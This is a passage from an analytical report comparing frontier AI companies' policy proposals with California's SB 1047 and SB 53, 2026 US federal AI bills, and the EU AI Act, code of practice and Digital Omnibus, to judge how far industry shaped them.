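The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Dinesh's. Officials probably used industry's technical suggestions on permits. On the larger questions, the companies' proposals mostly matched deregulatory aims the government had announced in January, before the RFI opened. When the companies asked for something politically risky, such as full preemption or a statement on copyright, they got less in the Plan.

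### California's SB 1047

The effect of company proposals is easier to trace in legislation than in White House plans, because legislatures publish successive versions of a bill. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is the clearest case of a company asking for changes to a frontier AI bill and getting many of them.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and guard against catastrophic harms such as mass casualties. An earlier version would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer for poor safety practices before any harm occurred, and would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee the law.

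In late July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the chair of the Assembly committee then considering the bill, offering support if the legislature amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers mainly for disasters they caused. It asked legislators to greatly narrow enforcement before any harm occurred, to drop the Frontier Model Division, and to let courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding liability.

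The committee amended the bill on 15 August. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for negligent practices alone, although a court could still order a company to stop doing something dangerous. The committee cut the division from the bill, gave some of its work to an existing state agency, and added a new board to set certain standards. It also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety plans, and softened the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

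This combination of changes seems unlikely to have occurred within a month without any influence from Anthropic. Many start-ups and investors had also attacked the division and the criminal penalties, but Wiener named Anthropic. He said the amendments did not include everything the company had requested but addressed its core concerns, along with those of others in the industry. A sponsor's statement is better evidence than similar wording, but it isn't conclusive, because Wiener needed votes and had a reason to publicize a leading AI company's growing support.

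The amendments weakened the bill, but they may also have removed rules that would have worked badly. To establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show that the earlier version served the public better.

A week after the amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

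Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but did not adopt its main argument. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Opponents might still have influenced him in private, but comparing the texts would reveal this only if he had borrowed their reasons.

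### SB 53

Newsom also asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state develop better rules. Their report became the basis of SB 53, the transparency law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025. The law closely resembles Anthropic's transparency proposal from July of that year, but the dates make it unlikely that the company wrote the law.

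| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 March 2025 | The experts publish a draft report favouring transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting |
| 17 June | They publish the final report |
| 7 July | Anthropic publishes its transparency proposal |
| 9 July | Wiener announces amendments that add published safety frameworks and incident reports to SB 53, which until then mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster |
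| August | OpenAI asks Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they have joined a comparable federal or European scheme |
| Early September | The legislature drops a future requirement for outside audits and settles the final thresholds |
| 8 September | Anthropic endorses the bill |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

Two days is very little time to turn a blog post into amendments. Anthropic may have talked to Wiener's staff earlier, but the experts had published the main ideas in March, and Wiener credited the experts. The experts, Anthropic and Wiener could also all have drawn on the safety frameworks that several developers were already publishing voluntarily. Anthropic may have had more influence by being among the first to adopt such a framework, in 2023, than through its proposal. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about companies influencing policy this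 way.

Differences in the details suggest that California did not copy Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic had suggested covering companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. California applied its main duties to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue and had trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing would have been fully covered by Anthropic's rules but would escape most of California's. The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The experts had recommended incident reports, but Anthropic's proposal did not include them among its main duties.

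Dropping the audits brought the bill closer to Anthropic's proposal of disclosure without outside checks, and the company endorsed the bill within days. Legislators may have dropped the audits as part of a bargain or in response to general complaints about cost, but the texts don't show which.

OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for. The state may accept compliance with a federal standard for incident reports only, and only if it judges that standard to be at least as strict. A company can't satisfy the rest of the law by joining a European scheme.

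In the clearest case of copying, Anthropic borrowed from California's SB 53. Anthropic's 2026 framework replaced the company's own earlier figure with the law's $500 million and largely followed the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Because SB 53 came first, these matches are not evidence that the framework influenced the law.

### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by December 2026, but none had become law. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in early June and introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

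#### Where the text came from

The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed it. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, though the developer could pay for the audit. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face assessments by an "independent verification organisation", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

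This resembles OpenAI's 2 June proposal for annual auditors and certified private assessors, but the published proposal was not the cause. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, shows that licensed verifiers were already in the June draft, which came out about two days after OpenAI's paper. Two days is too short to write a 269-page draft, so any influence OpenAI had on it came through earlier contacts.

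The idea of licensed verifiers had other backers. Fathom, a nonprofit that had promoted a similar scheme in California in 2025, was among the supporters quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. An earlier version appeared in a 2019 paper on "regulatory markets" by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. That paper would be hard to classify as either company influence or independent work.

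Much of the FRONTIER Act's wording appears to come from California's SB 53. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both also cover a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it. Listing the same four crimes in the same order is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The bill's June draft also had California's deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days in general and 24 hours in an emergency.

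OpenAI had told Congress to start from state laws, but drafters commonly do this unprompted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, visible in several state bills, on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Companies therefore had some indirect influence on the federal text through the earlier bills they had helped shape.

#### Where the July version differed from the companies' requests

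The bill sets a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Google proposed and California already used. This is ten times Anthropic's threshold. The new under secretary who would run the scheme could raise the threshold but not lower it, which conflicts with Anthropic's expectation that dangerous models will need less computing power over time. The bill does not include the capability test that Google wanted instead.

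The verifiers would check that a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A very useful model could pass even if it was quite dangerous. Under the main option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act on a significant risk of catastrophe however useful the model was.

On 15 September, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. His statement is stronger evidence of OpenAI's position than its June paper because the audit provisions had exact terms, but it leaves OpenAI free to oppose the rest of the bill.

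#### State law

The provisions on state law moved steadily away from what OpenAI wanted. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that clause as aimed at laws specifically regulating AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

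By July the sponsors had narrowed the clause. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte described the new bill as a uniform national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". Trahan later released a revised version without Obernolte, who had not signed on by early December. That version would not override any stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

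The revised bill gives states more freedom than either OpenAI or Anthropic had proposed. This change suggests that the companies' papers were not shaping the text. The bill needs Republican votes, however, so it could regain a preemption clause before it passes, which would bring it closer to the companies' proposals.

#### Two stricter bills

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, a power that OpenAI's June plan did not include.

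| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release | Closest company proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Anthropic's 2026 framework |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval | OpenAI's and Microsoft's calls for licences in 2023 |
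| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them | OpenAI's June 2026 plan for government testing, with a power to block added |

The MONITOR Act's licensing scheme is close to what Sam Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023. By 2026 OpenAI was no longer asking for licences, so the similarity can hardly reflect what it currently wants, though Altman's testimony may have helped make licensing respectable. The scheme also has a more recent source in the Trump administration's interventions in model releases that June. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

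The SAFE AI Act has the least in common with the companies' proposals. It would put government staff inside the companies to test models before both internal use and public release, whereas OpenAI proposed federal tests only for public releases. Khan argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

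The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had proposed a rule like this. Khan criticises OpenAI's plan for stating liability as a single principle and leaving others to turn it into a workable standard.

The bill's most unusual provision would let CAISI require a company to specify limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them, and then to stay within those limits. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Hassabis and OpenAI had both described slowing down as a collective decision, whereas the bill would let a single agency order an individual company to do so.

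Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Outside audits may begin before any of the bills takes effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

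## Company proposals compared with European law

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so readers can compare companies' requests with a finished law on advanced models. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, each agree on an amended version, and the three institutions then negotiate a final text in private. Most drafts become public, often through leaks, which helps show when a change was made.

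### OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI systems mainly by their use. Software for screening job applicants would be "high-risk", so its provider would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, while the provider of a spam filter would have almost no duties. The proposal didn't make clear how to treat general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, because customers could use them for either purpose. By mid-2022 the Council was drafting rules for these systems, and that September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper.

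OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" by itself, but accepted that customers could put it to high-risk uses. It worried that the Council's draft would cover all of OpenAI's systems by default. The draft let a provider avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI reasonably objected that this condition would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It wanted the law to exempt any provider that forbade high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

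The table sets this and OpenAI's other main requests beside the law.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems if the provider forbids high-risk uses and works to prevent misuse | General-purpose models are not high-risk in themselves, but their providers have separate duties |
| Don't treat a system as high-risk because its output could pass for human or authentic; rely on labelling rules | Such systems are not high-risk, but AI-generated content needs a machine-readable mark |
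| Allow safety updates without a new official assessment | No general exemption for safety updates, but changes planned in the original assessment don't need a new one |
| Leave out minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, unless they profile people |

The public learned of the paper in June 2023, after TIME obtained it from the Commission through freedom-of-information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compared it with the version of the Act that Parliament had approved that month. Parliament had dropped an earlier amendment on human-like text, which OpenAI had opposed, and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave providers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks, preventing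 illegal content and disclosing copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups.

The text Perrigo called final was Parliament's negotiating position, and the Act that was later agreed goes further. Since August 2025, a company releasing a new general-purpose model has had to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold Anthropic later used in its 2026 framework. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce severe risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,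 whichever is higher.

OpenAI can't avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses, so it did not get the exemption it had proposed. The Council had already left out OpenAI's wording in December 2022, three months after officials received the paper, when it agreed on a version that still contained the clause about "sufficient reasons".

OpenAI did get its broader request, that general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves, but several others had asked for the same thing. According to Perrigo, Google and Microsoft had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not those that build general-purpose systems. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes a "fierce Big Tech lobbying offensive" on the subject. US officials made a similar argument in October 2022, calling such duties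 for all providers "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" in an informal paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). American companies may have lobbied their own government too, but legislators could also have reached this position by keeping to the Commission's original principle of regulating uses.

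The exemption for minor uses is better evidence of influence. It appeared after OpenAI had raised the issue, and Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But almost any company selling office software would have wanted the same exemption.

ChatGPT probably affected OpenAI's treatment under the Act more than the white paper did, and in the opposite direction. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two months after sending the paper. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised legislators. Fortune (2023) reported that by March 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators were proposing extensive duties for general-purpose AI and were "on roughly the same page" as the Council.

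OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at policymakers' request, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, and that it had supported the separate category for foundation models. The claim that policymakers requested the paper is plausible. OpenAI staff had met Commission officials in June 2022, and an official complained to Perrigo that the staff "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". The white paper may have been OpenAI's answer.

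#### What the published documents left out

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's public statements showed that Altman wanted licences for the most powerful models, but not which clauses of the AI Act his company wanted to remove. The two positions can be consistent, since Altman was talking about more capable systems than GPT-3, and OpenAI praised the Act in its private white paper. But the white paper was much more useful for predicting what OpenAI would ask a legislator to do, because it cited articles by number and offered replacement wording.

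The paper stayed private until TIME published it six days after Parliament's vote, so opponents of OpenAI's amendments had no chance to answer its arguments before the vote. Companies choose which papers to publish, and they have a reason to publish popular principles and keep unpopular amendments private. A single paper can't show how often they do this, but it does show that a search limited to company websites can miss the most specific requests.

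### The code of practice

The AI Act describes developers' duties only in broad terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose models, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. The code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act.

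While the experts were still drafting, Google objected to copyright rules and outside testing that it thought went beyond the Act, and Meta said it would not sign the draft as it stood. Fortune (2025) reported in March that some lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. The draft at that time made it optional to assess several risks to democracy and fundamental rights.

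Under the final code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Outside evaluators must test the most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Outside testing stayed in the code despite Google's objection, though the companies' complaints may have helped produce the exceptions.

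OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by early August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. When Google signed, it said it still feared that the code and the AI Act would slow AI in Europe, citing copyright, delayed approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would hold back advanced AI in Europe and the businesses that wanted to build on it. Kaplan had a point about scope, because the Act requires developers to evaluate the riskiest models but doesn't clearly require them to use outside evaluators. Meta still had to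 comply with the Act and would have to show that it did in some other way.

Signing the European code, like endorsing a bill, commits a company to more than publishing a white paper does. OpenAI accepted outside evaluation in Europe more than a year before it backed the audit provisions of an American bill. It also wanted California to accept the code in place of the state's own rules.

### The Digital Omnibus

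On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several laws. Half of it would amend the AI Act, and the other half would amend rules on data, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Commission described the changes as technical simplifications and published no full impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argues that many of the changes were substantive and needed a full assessment. An assessment would also have made it easier to judge whether officials had reasons of their own for each change.

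#### Seven matches out of eight

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, compares eight changes proposed in the package with what technology companies had requested, quoting from lobby papers. Another campaign group, The Good Lobby (2026), summarised the result as seven close matches. The exception concerned decisions made entirely by software, such as refusing someone a loan, where the first two groups thought insurers had been decisive.

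The campaigners give no rule for choosing the changes or the quotations, so the figure of seven out of eight is not a success rate for the industry. They also wanted to defeat the package, and end by calling on readers to help. One proposal they left out would have let people accept or refuse tracking once, in their browser, instead of on every website. Advertising companies such as Google had good reason to dislike this, since a single refusal could apply across the web. The proposal was the only part of the package that civil society welcomed, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

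Some company proposals closely match European ones. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Google asked the Commission to extend this to "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and the Commission proposed something very similar. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had made nearly the same request, so the match suggests the influence of the industry more than of Google in particular.

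Google's proposal matches the Commission's much less closely on people's right to see their own data. Both would have changed the same paragraph of the GDPR, but Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests that would take "disproportionate effort", while the Commission proposed letting them refuse when someone abused the right for purposes unrelated to data protection. The Commission's proposal was closer to the German government's concern.

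Like large American companies, some European leaders and businesses wanted to delay the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in July. Smaller firms mostly spoke through associations. Bitkom, a German digital association whose members range from start-ups to large American companies, supported the aims of several changes but found some of the wording unclear.

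By December 2026, the EU had adopted two of the seven matching changes in modified form and rejected one. The other four and the change on automated decisions were still under negotiation.

| Proposed change | Other support or reasons | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the rules for high-risk AI | European companies and some governments; late technical standards | Adopted, with fixed dates |
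| Allow sensitive data for bias detection in all AI systems | Bitkom supported the aim | Adopted, but only where "strictly necessary" |
| End registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Connect Europe, a telecoms association | Rejected; registration stays in a simpler form |
| Narrow the definition of personal data | Business groups; a recent court ruling | Council opposes it |
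| Let companies refuse more requests for personal data | German government | Under negotiation |
| Confirm that companies can train AI on personal data without consent | Data protection authorities had said this could already be lawful | Council supports it, with a right to object |
| Move cookie rules into the GDPR | Publishers and telecoms companies had long opposed the existing rules | Council opposes the move but wants more exceptions |
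| Allow more fully automated decisions | Insurers | Council removed the main change from an early draft |

#### What the EU adopted

The AI half became law quickly. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release of 16 June 2026, *AI Act*. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

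The industry's biggest gain was a delay to the main rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. But two technology associations had asked for the rules to start at least 12 months after the technical standards were ready. Because the dates are fixed, companies will get less time than that if the standards are late again. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, so it helps frontier developers mainly when they or their customers sell high-risk systems.

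The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reason for the delay, which is that standards and national authorities were behind schedule, making compliance harder than expected. The standards were indeed late, so some delay was likely even without lobbying, although companies' own employees help write the standards.

Registration is the clearest case of an industry request that the Commission accepted but that did not make it into the final law. A provider that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still list it in a public database. Dot Europe, an association whose members include large technology companies, wanted to end this duty, and the Commission agreed. The Jacques Delors Centre notes that the change would have saved about €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. Parliament and the Council kept registration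 and called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They also added a ban on AI systems that make fake nude images of people without their consent.

#### The unfinished data rules

The data half has moved more slowly, and national governments have removed much of what the Commission proposed. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign network EDRi, welcomed a Council draft that had dropped the new definition of personal data. France and Poland supported that decision in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). By May, a new draft had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favoured reform. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv,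 objected to the retreat, so American technology companies were not the only ones that stood to lose from it.

The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data but added rules on data in which a code replaces a person's name. It also kept the proposal to let AI companies train on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", which was one of the industry's main requests. People could still object to this use of their data.

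The Council rejected the Commission's plan for cookies but still gave Google and Microsoft some of what they wanted. Both companies had wanted to move the cookie rules into the GDPR or, failing that, to widen the exceptions to the consent requirement. Google's examples included measuring a website's audience and preventing fraud. The Council chose wider exceptions, including for audience measurement and device security, and dropped the browser setting. Rudl reports that Germany and France had opposed the setting because they feared it would harm the European economy, so they had their own reasons for dropping it, which also suited Google. Germany nevertheless voted against the Council's overall position, as did Austria and Estonia.

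Parliament expects to agree on its own version in February 2027, after which the final negotiations can begin. According to *Ranking*, an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb, MEPs have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, so any of the Commission's deleted changes could still return.

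## What interviews, hearings and news reports show about industry influence

Researchers have interviewed policy experts, read transcripts of Senate hearings and coded news reports to look for influence that they couldn't find by comparing a company's paper with a law. Such a comparison can't show how an idea reached an official, or which ideas officials dropped before anyone wrote them down.

### What policy experts described

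Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews online in January and February 2024. They chose interviews because most information about industry influence isn't public, and kept them anonymous to allow more in-depth conversations about the policy process. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so no interviewee had such an employer to protect, but none could describe a developer's current lobbying firsthand.

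The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies shape research through money, jobs or access to computing power, came up in ten, and information management, such as withholding facts about how a model was trained, came up in nine. Only one expert mentioned information overload, the tactic closest to Wagner's original idea of information capture. That fits Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses don't seem to overwhelm agencies with citations.

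These numbers show which tactics the experts thought were important, not how often companies use them or how well they work. Showing the experts a list may also have raised some counts, because recognising a tactic is easier than thinking of one. The researchers didn't choose their interviewees at random, so 15 out of 17 is weak evidence of the share of all AI policy experts who would agree.

Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three mentioned the danger that companies would use regulation against competitors, which dominates public discussion of regulatory capture. One thought AI companies weren't yet trying to do this because their products weren't commercially successful, a reason that no longer applies to OpenAI or Anthropic. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

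Most of the experts interviewed also did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. No US regulation of these systems was being enforced at the time, so there was little to capture. The interviews predate California's fight over SB 1047 and the White House's AI Action Plan, so we can't tell from them whether the same experts would answer differently now.

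### How a company's own practices become the starting point

Companies can begin setting the policy agenda with documents that don't propose a law. In 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One expert told Wei and colleagues that announcements like these in effect set the agenda for regulation.

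A legislator who wants to regulate AI needs definitions, a list of risks and some assurance that companies can comply, and a published safety framework offers all three. Once other developers adopt similar frameworks, the legislator can describe the approach as normal industry practice, and the debate turns to how strict the framework should be. Ideas from outside these frameworks, such as limits on police use of AI, then have to compete with an existing template.

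A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might welcome a law requiring what it already does, because it would spend little more on compliance while its competitors had to catch up. California's SB 53, for example, made large developers publish the kind of framework that several of them already had. But the public gained something too, since a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it likes.

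The same staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, where the other side can produce more numbers and knows them better. Groups without technical staff may find it hard to take part, even when the question is political. Wei and colleagues add that technical discussion can also improve a law. The staffer gave an example of both effects, in which a cryptocurrency exchange sent Congress former senior officials who offered real expertise on cybercrime, mixed with points that suited the company.

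### The argument from immature science

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, take the worry about technical arguments further. They argue that safety techniques, whatever protection they offer, can also steer governments away from binding rules. Their case about evaluations has four main premises:

1. Developers present their evaluations as rigorous. Anthropic says its tests give "strong evidence" of a model's abilities, and OpenAI describes its own as "science-backed".
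2. Developers build these evaluations into voluntary "if-then" commitments. If a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, the company promises to add certain safeguards.
3. When governments consider binding rules, developers emphasise that the science of evaluation is young. OpenAI did so in a public comment in 2023. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a letter about SB 1047 that this was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".
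4. Government institutes, universities and outside evaluators work to improve the tests, sometimes with industry money. This gives the voluntary commitments scientific authority, and makes more research look like the natural next step for policy.

Yew and Judge conclude that companies can keep oversight voluntary by citing the tests as proof of responsibility and the tests' immaturity as a reason to wait. Their argument can hold even if the tests are useful and the companies didn't plan this.

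The first two premises are hard to dispute, because anyone can read the companies' safety frameworks. The third doesn't necessarily show that the companies are inconsistent, because a test can be reliable enough for a company to use this month and replace the next, yet too unsettled to write into a statute that may take years to amend. Such doubts also come from outside industry. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that legislators are wrong to treat safety benchmarks like crash tests for cars, because a model's score does not indicate how it will behave after release. If so, companies can't safely rely on benchmarks for their own decisions either, and the argument doesn't favour voluntary commitments over law.

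Anthropic's position on SB 1047 also fits the argument less well than the quotation suggests. The company wanted the law to punish developers mainly for disasters they caused. That would have been a binding rule, and it wouldn't have required legislators to agree on a test, so in this case the immaturity of the science was a reason for a different kind of law.

On the fourth premise, Yew and Judge point to the AI Safety Fund, which funds research on evaluations with money that comes partly from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also note that the British government's testing institute often doesn't publish its findings or say whether companies acted on them. The public may then be reassured that testing took place without learning the results. Still, a government that wants to enforce binding rules will need people who know how to test models, and they can learn at an institute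 like this.

Since Yew and Judge wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding federal rules, so the prediction that oversight would stay voluntary looks wrong so far. Their related prediction that industry would remain the technical authority looks more accurate. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, for example, developers and the evaluators they hire would still choose the tests.

Legislators don't always accept technical arguments. In 2021, Google told the European Commission that some privacy techniques, which let a company train a model without seeing the underlying data, would make it hard to comply with the AI Act's rules on datasets. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for these techniques. Google also wanted the Act to exempt open-source software and largely succeeded, although the exemption doesn't cover high-risk or prohibited uses.

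### Shared assumptions in Senate hearings

Influence is harder to see when it consists of beliefs that nobody at a hearing questions. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) searched for such beliefs in six AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with the one where Sam Altman called for licences. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony.

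Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos about the understandings of AI that recurred. Three stood out:

- **Tremendous benefits.** AI will help to cure diseases and stop climate change, so its harms are worth bearing.
- **Inevitability.** Nobody can stop AI's development, so there is little point in trying to slow it.
- **AI nationalism.** American companies build AI that promotes American values, and heavy regulation would endanger the country's lead.

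The best example concerns AI's benefits. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with problems such as curing cancer, but said its current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

Leach's evidence that senators took the other two assumptions from industry is weaker, because some of the senators quoted spoke before the industry figures they supposedly followed. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke in May 2023 and Dally in September. Leach also writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry had laid it out. The example is a remark Senator Chris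 Coons made at the first hearing, but Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, the executive who made the argument most fully, testified at the fifth. Coons could have been responding to other witnesses, or he could already have been worried about China.

The study was also likely to find these themes because Leach set out to look for understandings that relied on familiar ideas of technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest. Leach appears to have coded the testimony alone and doesn't report how often each theme came up or was disputed. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and classifies only eight purely as technology industry. Three of those eight led start-ups invited to a hearing on election deepfakes. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley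 professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

A shared assumption can also do less damage than Leach suggests. Blumenthal told the second hearing that he didn't think a pause would happen, but he also co-wrote the licensing framework that Microsoft's Brad Smith praised that September. Believing that AI was coming anyway didn't stop him from wanting strict rules. Some shared assumptions may also be correct. Leach agrees with the linguist Emily Bender that AI will never live up to its hype, but that claim already looks doubtful given how much the models have improved since the hearings.

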